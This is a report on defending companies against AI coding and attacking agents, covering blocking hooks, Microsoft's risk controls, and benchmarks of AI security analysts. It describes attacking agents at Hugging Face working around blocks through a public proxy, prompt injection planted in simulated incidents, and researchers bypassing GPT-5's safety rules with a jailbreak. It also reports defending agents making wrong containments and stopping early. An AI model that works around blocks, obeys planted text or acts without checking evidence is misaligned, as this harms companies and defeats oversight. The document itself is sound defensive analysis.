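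Serious damage can happen between two hourly scans. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker exploited a flaw in a public Marimo notebook, a web page for running Python code. An AI agent then appears to have led the rest of the attack, which took under an hour to reach a database and copy data out. The agents at Hugging Face moved more slowly. They had full control of one server by 19:53 on 11 July and gained administrative access to several clusters at 22:43, so an hourly scan would have run two or three times in between.

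These rates need some caution because most of the 17,613 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), and many agents performed them. One coding agent on a laptop may be slower. But a SOC has to keep up with the combined rate, and even a slow agent can leak a password in one message.

Waiting for an analyst before the first containment step is therefore hard to justify. *Agentic security*, a post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends containing some agent behaviour automatically and escalating the rest to a person. A reasonable way to decide which is which is by how easily the company can reverse the response. Pausing the wrong session delays an employee by a few minutes, but revoking the wrong service's credentials could stop a whole company from sending invoices, so a person should normally make that decision.

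### Limits and approvals before an action

A company can also prevent some actions. A sandbox such as Codex's limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent tries to do. It works even if an attack goes unrecognised, which is a large advantage over detection rules. However, anything the agent can reach from inside the sandbox may become a way out, as the package store did at OpenAI.

AWS warns that the risk rises sharply when one agent has access to sensitive data, can communicate externally and reads untrusted content. It recommends designs in which no single component has all three. An agent that answers support tickets needs customer data, has to read what strangers write, and communicates externally through its replies. Removing its web access would not have stopped the attack through ticket 4127, because the agent's reply carried the bank details. The company would also have to check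 replies before they went out, or limit the agent to one customer's records.

Approval prompts leave the decision to the employee. They can stop an action that no rule anticipated, but only if the employee understands what the action does and why the agent is attempting it. A hijacked agent may give a misleading reason.

Hooks let a program make the decision instead. Cursor and Claude Code added them in late 2025. At set points in its loop, the agent program runs an outside script and passes it the current data, such as a prompt. The script can record the data, change it or block the next step.

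### Why Uber moved from detection to hooks

Uber added hooks to ADR partly because alerts came late. Its detector also produced more alerts about exposed credentials than analysts could review by hand, and the teams that owned those credentials had to replace them.

Uber's hook scans each prompt before it goes to Cursor or Claude Code. It checks for text that matches the format of a known type of credential. It also measures entropy, or how random a string of characters looks, because generated passwords and access keys usually look much more random than words or file names. If the hook finds a likely secret, it can block the prompt.

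Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the hook flagged 212 unique items, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. About half of ADR's own alerts were false, but credentials are easier to detect because they have recognisable formats. Li and colleagues don't report the hook's recall, so it is unclear how many credentials it missed.

Li and colleagues say that simple checks work for fixed patterns like these but fail when the decision depends on what a tool does, what led to the action or what the company's policies allow. In the Jira case, the employee's prompt is a harmless request for a summary, so Uber's hook would let it through. The agent finds the SSH keys later, on its own. A second hook could inspect each file the agent tries to open, but it would need a rule about when an agent may read SSH keys, because employees sometimes want it to. A hook that looked for credentials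 in outgoing messages could also miss secrets that were encoded, like those at Hugging Face.

### Blocking products, shipped and in preview

HOL Guard is a free, open-source program that makes similar checks for individual users. It pauses risky actions by Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and several other agents and prompts the user for a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *HOL Guard*). It runs entirely on the user's machine, and a typical check takes less than 50 milliseconds.

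Users choose one of four settings: Gentle, Balanced, Strict or Paranoid. Balanced, the default, asks the user about access to secrets, destructive commands, signs of prompt injection and attempts to persist on the machine. It only warns about network connections and scripts in software packages, so its response to Forever's AGENTS.md file might have depended on whether it recognised the package as malicious. Strict also acts on weaker signals, and Paranoid interrupts any unfamiliar action from an external tool server.

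HOL Guard's detection rules are public, so an attacker can read them and reword a command to evade them. Michael Kantor, HOL's president, told Pogorelec that hiding the rules would not be a real security boundary. HOL Guard also analyses the structure of a command, including any commands nested inside it, and checks the files and network addresses involved. Kantor acknowledges that the tool still uses pattern matching, and the company says it does not completely prevent prompt injection.

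Microsoft has several blocking controls for companies, mostly at an early stage. Agents can call their tools through its Agent 365 gateway, which notifies Defender of each attempted action. Microsoft says Defender can then block a malicious or risky action before it runs. Coding agents, however, run many commands locally, outside any gateway. For these commands, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announces that Defender will extend runtime protection to local agents on Windows. Microsoft (2026) had earlier offered some customers device policies that block common ways of running OpenClaw. This approach is simpler because it doesn't require judging individual actions.

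Microsoft's software can also reduce an agent's access as its risk score rises. Abdo (2026) introduced these controls in October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), the software can stop an agent from changing data while still letting it read, narrow the data and networks it can reach, end temporary access early, require a person's approval for larger actions, or shut the agent down.

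Removing write permission is a good first response to an agent that might delete records. It does little against an agent that is stealing them, because theft requires only reading data and sending it somewhere, so a company would want to narrow that agent's reach first. The controls also depend on the score rising in time. At 320 actions an hour, an agent could take about 27 more actions during a five-minute delay.

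| Control | Stage |
|---|---|
| Hooks in Cursor and Claude Code | Released in late 2025 |
| HOL Guard | Released |
| Device policies against OpenClaw | Early-access programme, May 2026 |
| Defender checks at the Agent 365 gateway | Preview |
| Defender runtime protection for local Windows agents | Announced on 17 November 2026 |
| Microsoft's changing risk score for each agent | Preview since 17 November 2026 |

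The Microsoft 365 E7 licence, which includes the risk controls, costs $99 per user per month, according to Digital Matters. A company that can't pay for it can still use hooks and sandboxes, but someone has to write and maintain the rules.

### What blocking costs

Every blocking rule will sometimes stop legitimate work. Uber had only six false alarms in hundreds of thousands of sessions, but that count covers just one easily recognised kind of secret. Broader rules, like the one that stopped Codex from downloading Python, interrupt work more often, and HOL Guard's stricter settings are designed to do so.

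Users may respond by turning the protection off. Kantor told Pogorelec that HOL has no reliable figures on how many people choose stricter or looser settings or stop using HOL Guard, because it collects no usage data by default. The package has more than 552,000 downloads, but that number includes copies people have since removed or disabled.

Approval prompts can fail even when they stay on. In the invoice example, an agent that asked before every command would interrupt the employee forty times for one request. After approving the first thirty without a problem, she may not read the next one carefully. A company could measure how often people approve something harmful out of habit by mixing a few simulated dangerous requests with the real ones and counting how many employees approve them, much as many companies already test staff with fake phishing emails. The popularity of permission-bypass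 flags doesn't measure this, and neither does a high approval rate, since most of what agents ask to do is harmless.

Blocking one action may also lead the agent to try another, as it did with Codex. The agents at Hugging Face did this with more serious results. When they couldn't send traffic out directly, they relayed it through a public proxy hosted on Hugging Face's platform. The company restricted which web addresses a dataset could load, so the agents pointed a dataset at files on the server. Fortune quotes Hugging Face's assessment that agents increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced".

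These cases show that agents work around blocks, but not how often. They are still a good reason to connect blocking to containment. If a hook refuses a command but lets the session continue, the agent can keep trying. A company could instead pause the session after a few refusals and alert the SOC. That would also have paused Codex when it was harmlessly trying to install Python, and someone would have had to review the session and restart it.

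## AI agents as security analysts and responders

Someone has to review each session that a hook pauses, and most SOCs already have more alerts than they can investigate. Security companies now offer AI agents to do some of that work, and in some products the agents also carry out the response.

### Playbooks, assistants and defending agents

SOCs automated parts of their work long before language models. A response playbook is a list of steps that someone writes in advance and a program runs whenever a certain alert arrives. For a phishing report, it might look up the sender, search other mailboxes for the same message, delete the copies and open a ticket. A playbook follows the same steps every time, so it works badly in cases its author didn't foresee. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues say in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) that the platforms running playbooks still need a lot of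 customisation and manual work, because incidents vary and keep changing.

An AI assistant answers an analyst's questions. The analyst might paste in a PowerShell command and ask what it does, then decide whether to believe the answer and what to look at next.

A defending agent chooses its own steps. It works in the same loop as a coding agent, but its tools search logs, read emails and look up web addresses instead of editing code. The second tier of Uber's ADR is one example. Some defending agents only deliver a verdict, while others can also isolate a machine or reset an account. A playbook that uses a language model only to summarise a phishing email isn't a defending agent, because its steps are still fixed.

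### One alert, from hypothesis to action

In the accounts-department intrusion, a behavioural rule could have reported the new script in the laptop's startup folder. A defending agent might handle that alert as follows:

1. **Hypotheses.** The agent lists explanations for the script. An installer, the IT department, a coding agent or an intruder could have put it there.
2. **Query.** It asks the EDR records which program wrote the file. The answer is PowerShell, during a Quick Assist session. An installer or a coding agent now looks unlikely, but IT support and an intruder both fit.
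3. **Further queries.** To separate those two, the agent looks for a help-desk ticket and finds none. It then checks the employee's sign-ins and finds one from another country shortly before. The EDR records also show that someone listed the saved credentials.
4. **Evidence.** The agent notes which records support each explanation, so that an analyst can look them up.
5. **Verdict.** It concludes that an intruder is probably using the laptop.
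6. **Action.** It isolates the laptop if the SOC has authorised that, or asks an analyst to approve it.

If the agent had stopped after the second step, it might have closed the alert as IT support. The agent that Jajodia and colleagues built for testing works in a similar cycle of planning a step, running a tool and summarising the output. The summary is necessary because log searches can return more text than a model can take in, but a summary can leave out a crucial line.

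### How this differs from an EDR rule

A behavioural rule is a fixed test. Its author decides in advance which details of an event to examine, and the same event always produces the same result. A defending agent chooses its next query from everything it has found so far:

qₙ₊₁ = π(a, q₁, r₁, …, qₙ, rₙ)

Here a is the alert, each q is a query, each r is the result of a query, and π is the model with its instructions. The startup-folder rule could not have checked for a help-desk ticket, because nobody wrote that step into it. The agent could, but another time it might run different queries and reach a different verdict.

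Agents are also far too expensive to examine every event. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) spent an average of 31 cents in model and search fees on each question Claude Opus 4.8 investigated. At that price, investigating one question per alert would cost an organisation with 4,330 alerts a day about $1,340 a day, and many alerts would take several questions. A rule, by contrast, can check trillions of events and block an action as it happens.

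Defending agents therefore still need rules to give them a starting point. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o different parts of a company's logs. GPT-4o scored 0.459 out of 1 with only the alerts that existing rules had produced, 0.260 with both the alerts and the raw logs, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. The test favoured the alerts because Wu and colleagues had built the questions from them, but the raw logs clearly made the search harder.

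Agents may also write detection rules. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues) tests whether agents can read a report about an attack, explore logs and produce a working rule. An analyst can run such a rule on old logs before trusting it, which is easier than checking an agent's judgement on every alert.

### Analysts with and without AI

The best-controlled evidence concerns assistants. In 2023 Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, reports that the assistant made them 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate, but notes that participants knew whether they had it and that Microsoft was testing its own product. The survey also covers a field study in which 45 analysts in one SOC sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months,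 or about seven per analyst per month. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about what a command meant.

Experienced analysts may gain less from AI assistants. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of these tools, puts the gain in speed at 22% to 26% but reports that experts were about 26% slower on one response task. It also links AI assistance in live operations with a roughly 30% reduction in the time to resolve incidents. That figure doesn't come from a randomised comparison, so the incidents or teams with assistance may have differed in other ways.

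Part of the explanation may be the cost of correcting mistakes. In a simplified version of the model in *From Hype to ROI*, a task takes 1 unit of time without AI and η with it. If the AI's answer is wrong, the analyst has to do the task again, which takes 1 + β because the wrong answer may have misled her. With an error rate of e, the expected time is

η + e(1 + β).

If assistance cuts the time needed for the first attempt by 26%, η is 0.74. When errors are immediately obvious, β is 0 and the assistant saves time as long as fewer than 26% of its answers are wrong. If a wrong answer makes the second attempt take 50% longer, that limit falls to about 17%. An expert who already works quickly has less time to save but still has to find the same errors.

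Errors in AI-written text are a particular problem when nobody checks it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained mistakes, while those analysts wrote with its help took less effort and were easier to read.

### Investigations with a question to answer

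Most tests of defending agents give the agent a set of logs and a specific question. ExCyTIn-Bench uses 57 tables of logs from a fictional company where Wu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks. For each question, the agent starts from one alert and must find a related detail, such as the identifier of an account the attacker used. It has up to 25 steps to query the database and answer.

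A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer that includes the finding just before the solution earns 0.4, and the finding before that earns another 0.16. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reports that the best score in an earlier version of the results was 0.368, so models improved quickly on this test.

Meta's *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models with multiple-choice questions about malware run in a sandbox and about published threat reports. According to SentinelLABS, the share of fully correct answers ranged from the teens to the high twenties for malware and from 43% to 53% for threat reports. Random guessing would have scored 0.63% and 1.7%, so the models understood a good deal, but they still got most of the malware questions wrong.

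Jajodia and colleagues tested models on 25 incidents from analyst training sites, with 229 questions in total. The best model answered every question correctly for only eight incidents. A fully correct investigation becomes less likely as the number of questions grows. An agent that answers 85% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get nine in a row right only 23% of the time.

Kassianik and colleagues (July 2026) report the highest scores. They tested models on a public exercise from Splunk, which makes log-search software. The exercise has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Because it dates from 2017 and solutions are online, they also asked the models the same questions without logs or tools.

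| Model | Score with logs and tools | Score from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Opus 4.8 came first, but it could earn half the points without opening a log, probably because it had seen the answers in training. The results for Terra and Fable 5 are better evidence of skill, since those models could answer little without investigating. But in most cases the agents received the answers to earlier questions, so the work was more like continuing an investigation than starting one. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Terra again later in July, it scored 77.9%. They don't know why the score changed, and a SOC that chooses a model based on one run may get worse results than it expected.

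More searching did not bring better results. Opus 4.8 made about six or seven tool calls per question, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 48 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score by less than one percentage point.

SentinelLABS, part of SentinelOne, objects that these benchmarks test isolated questions when the hardest part of an analyst's job is deciding what to ask. This criticism is fair, and agents have done much worse on tests that supply no question.

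### Judging alerts and hunting without a lead

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on tasks that included judging whether an alert was real. With logs in a compact format, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both flagged all ten attacks. GPT-5 also flagged 15 of 166 harmless extracts (9%), and Gemini flagged 134 (81%). Gemini's perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless activity, because a model that flags nearly everything would catch most attacks anyway.

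GPT-5's result is more useful, but ten attacks are too few to rely on. A model that catches 74% of attacks would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. In a harder task, models searched one set of logs for an intruder's moves to other machines, and none found more than seven of the 19.

The false alarms often came from unusual names and high volumes of activity, and coding agents produce plenty of both. A defending agent could therefore mistake harmless activity for a threat, just as the rule that raised the alert did, and give a persuasive explanation for its conclusion.

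*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) also removed the starting alert. Agents received between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records and had to find the exact time of each malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, found 3.8% of the events. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every ATT&CK tactic, and none did. No model passed in a later round with 11 models and more than 880 runs either, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

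Several agents stopped early because they judged the task complete. Security Today (2026) links this to a difference between attack and defence. An attacker knows when the break-in has succeeded, but a defender doesn't know how many malicious events there are to find.

The scoring was strict, because a SOC can often stop an attack after finding a small part of it. It also favoured rule-based detection, because Chona and colleagues identified the malicious events with rules written in Sigma, a common format for sharing detection rules. A product running the same rules should have found all of those events.

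Chona and colleagues work for Simbian, which sells AI agents to SOCs. TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense* repeats the company's claim that its product reaches 95% accuracy at customers. Accuracy is a poor measure for alerts, because if 95% of them are harmless, a program that closes every alert is 95% accurate but misses every attack.

### Simulated defence and wrong containments

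Simulations can test what a defending agent does as well as what it concludes. In the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests, software defends a simulated network against an automated attacker by choosing an action each turn, such as analysing a machine or restoring it. Most entrants trained their programs on many simulated attacks. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that a defender using only a language model matched the strongest trained program submitted to the second contest, without any retraining. However, the simulation offers only a short list of actions and does not include the business operations or customers that a real response could disrupt.

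In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a simulation with more realistic evidence. An attacker sends a phishing email, steals credentials, moves to other machines and finally steals data. The defending agent has 15 steps to search logs, read alerts and emails, and contain the attack by isolating machines, blocking web domains or resetting accounts. Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
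|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless machines, domains or accounts. About three in ten containments were wrong. Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made mistakes in fewer incidents, but much of that difference comes from Sonnet acting less often. Sonnet made at least one wrong containment in 72% of the incidents where it acted, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek.

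Barnes has no results from human analysts for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all four models tested. But the agents' main fault was failing to check before acting, and a more capable model won't necessarily check more often. In 46% to 62% of containments, depending on the model, the agent had not first looked up trustworthy evidence about the machine, domain or account it was acting against.

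### How Hugging Face investigated its intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of defenders using AI against AI agents. Hugging Face caught it with a triage system that used language models to separate real signals in its telemetry from daily noise, but the agents had entered on a Saturday and kept their access until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some of the delay came after detection.

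Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the log of the intruders' actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, collected technical traces of the attack, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, but that is its own estimate, since nobody repeated the investigation by hand.

The analysis sorted the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. According to Hugging Face, the actions came from logs that the attacking agents had left on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation. Most intruders don't leave such complete records, so the same method might recover much less from ordinary system logs.

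Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. Reconstructing an attack means sending a model large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the attack data, including any stolen credentials, inside the company.

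The analysis could not identify everything on the servers. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, says in a post for SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The attacking agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the servers, and responders couldn't tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding was safer than trusting a person or an automated tool to decide which files were harmless.

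### Project Perception and Guardian Agents

Microsoft's Project Perception divides defensive work among several agents. Red agents look for ways into a company's systems, blue agents investigate the findings and decide which ones matter, and green agents fix the problems. Futurum's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* describes an orchestrator agent that assigns work and a message system that carries findings between agents. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes the aim as closing gaps "as close to autonomously as possible". Microsoft says customers set the limits and approve high-impact actions. The system entered public preview in Defender on 3 August 2026.

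In October, Microsoft added Guardian Agents to deal with other AI agents. According to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026), they investigate when an agent's risk score changes. They can then recommend containment or apply it themselves, within rules that people control. Security staff direct them with what Microsoft calls playbooks, but unlike traditional playbooks, these specify an outcome and leave the steps to the Guardian Agents.

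Suppose the agent fixing the invoice export starts reading saved credentials and its risk score rises. A Guardian Agent, like a human analyst, would need the session record to decide whether the repair required those credentials.

There appear to be no public measurements of how many attacks either system misses or how many of its containments people later reverse. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) raises accuracy, permissions and oversight as open questions. Customers could collect some evidence themselves from Perception's session records, which, according to the United Nations University, include the agents' recommendations and people's approvals and interventions. They could count how often their staff overruled the agents and check who turned out to be right.

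### Misleading evidence and refusals

A defending agent has to read text that attackers wrote, including phishing emails, file names and commands, and attackers can use that text for prompt injection. Barnes planted instructions in every simulated incident and counted how often an agent acted on a detail that appeared only in those instructions. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions succeeded in at most 7% of incidents, while text that resembled ordinary business or security material succeeded in 15% to 25%.

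Keeping planted text away from the agent isn't practical, because the text is often part of the evidence, but a company can limit the actions it triggers. A small conventional program between the agent and its response tools could allow a containment only if a source outside the attacker's control supports it. For example, the program could accept a machine's identity from the EDR sensor's own records but not a machine name from an email. This check would also have stopped some of the unsupported containments in Barnes's tests that weren't caused by planted text.

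Models refuse routine investigations less often than Hugging Face's experience might suggest. In the Splunk exercise, Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals in five of Fable 5's 93 runs, two of Opus 4.8's and none of GPT-5.6's. But Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of a separate set of hacking tasks, and the evidence from a serious intrusion looks more like those tasks. Jajodia and colleagues got GPT-5 to finish all their scenarios only by using a known trick for bypassing its safety rules, which is a poor plan for an emergency.

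Model providers can relax the filters for verified customers. After OpenAI verified the account Kassianik and colleagues were using, GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the hacking tasks rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although other changes may have contributed. Lee advises against relying on such exceptions and recommends testing an open-weight model before an incident. A company should expect to lose some accuracy with an open-weight model. GLM 5.2, the one Hugging Face used, scored 68.2% on the Splunk exercise.

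### Wrong verdicts, wrong actions and broad access

When a defending agent wrongly closes an alert, nobody may find out. SOCs already run a similar risk, since the average organisation in the Ponemon survey never investigated 63% of its alerts. An agent that looks at every alert could miss some attacks and still be an improvement. The danger is greatest if the agent closes alerts that an analyst would otherwise have read.

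Analysts who recheck a random sample of an agent's closed alerts are unlikely to find missed attacks, because attacks are so rare. In Fishbein's data, about 15 of 73,000 AI-related alerts were real attacks, so a random sample of 300 would have a 6% chance of including at least one. Simulated attacks are a better test. If a SOC mixed 100 of them into the queue and the agent caught them all, the SOC could be 95% confident that the agent misses no more than about 3% of attacks like those. The SOC would learn less about how well the agent catches unfamiliar attacks.

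A fixed playbook can also help with agents that stop investigating too soon. The SOC could require the agent to run certain queries before it closes an alert, such as those for recent sign-ins and what the program did next, and leave it free to do more.

A wrong response action can halt a business. Human analysts make such mistakes too, but an agent can repeat one across hundreds of machines before anyone notices. Limiting how many machines an agent can isolate in an hour would contain the damage, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly.

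The agent's access is another risk. It may need to search every employee's email, sign-ins and commands to investigate any alert, and it needs control over their machines and accounts to respond. An attacker who hijacked the agent would gain the same access and control. Riley says Microsoft's new permission system prevents an agent from holding more authority than the person it works for, but this limit offers little protection here because a security analyst already has very broad authority.

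Splitting the work reduces the risk. One agent can have permission to read the logs but not change anything, while a separate program carries out a short list of approved responses. An attacker who misled the agent could then trigger only those responses. The agent would still see a lot of private data, so its outside connections need tight limits.

### Which decisions to automate

The evidence is much stronger for gathering information than for acting on it.

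| Task | Evidence so far | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining commands and drafting summaries | A controlled trial and field studies with analysts | The agent drafts and an analyst checks |
| Collecting and linking the records behind an alert | Good benchmark scores on guided questions, and Hugging Face's investigation | The agent |
| Closing an alert as harmless | Small tests with many false alarms and few attacks | The agent, for types of alert on which it has passed simulated attacks |
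| Pausing an agent session or isolating one laptop | Frequent wrong containments in simulation, but easy to reverse | The agent, when strong evidence supports it |
| Revoking a service's credentials or shutting down servers | No good evidence that agents do this safely | A person |
| Declaring a network free of intruders | Very low scores when hunting without a lead | A person |

Lee recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, which attacking agents can't easily distinguish from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so an attempt to sign in with one is strong enough evidence to pause the session automatically. An employee's coding agent might trigger this alarm by trying every password it finds, but that would be worth interrupting too.

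If a decision is left to a person, someone must be available to make it. Lee argues in the post-mortem that each agent should have a named owner and that someone should have authority, agreed in advance, to shut it down. At Hugging Face, that person would have had to be available on a Saturday night.
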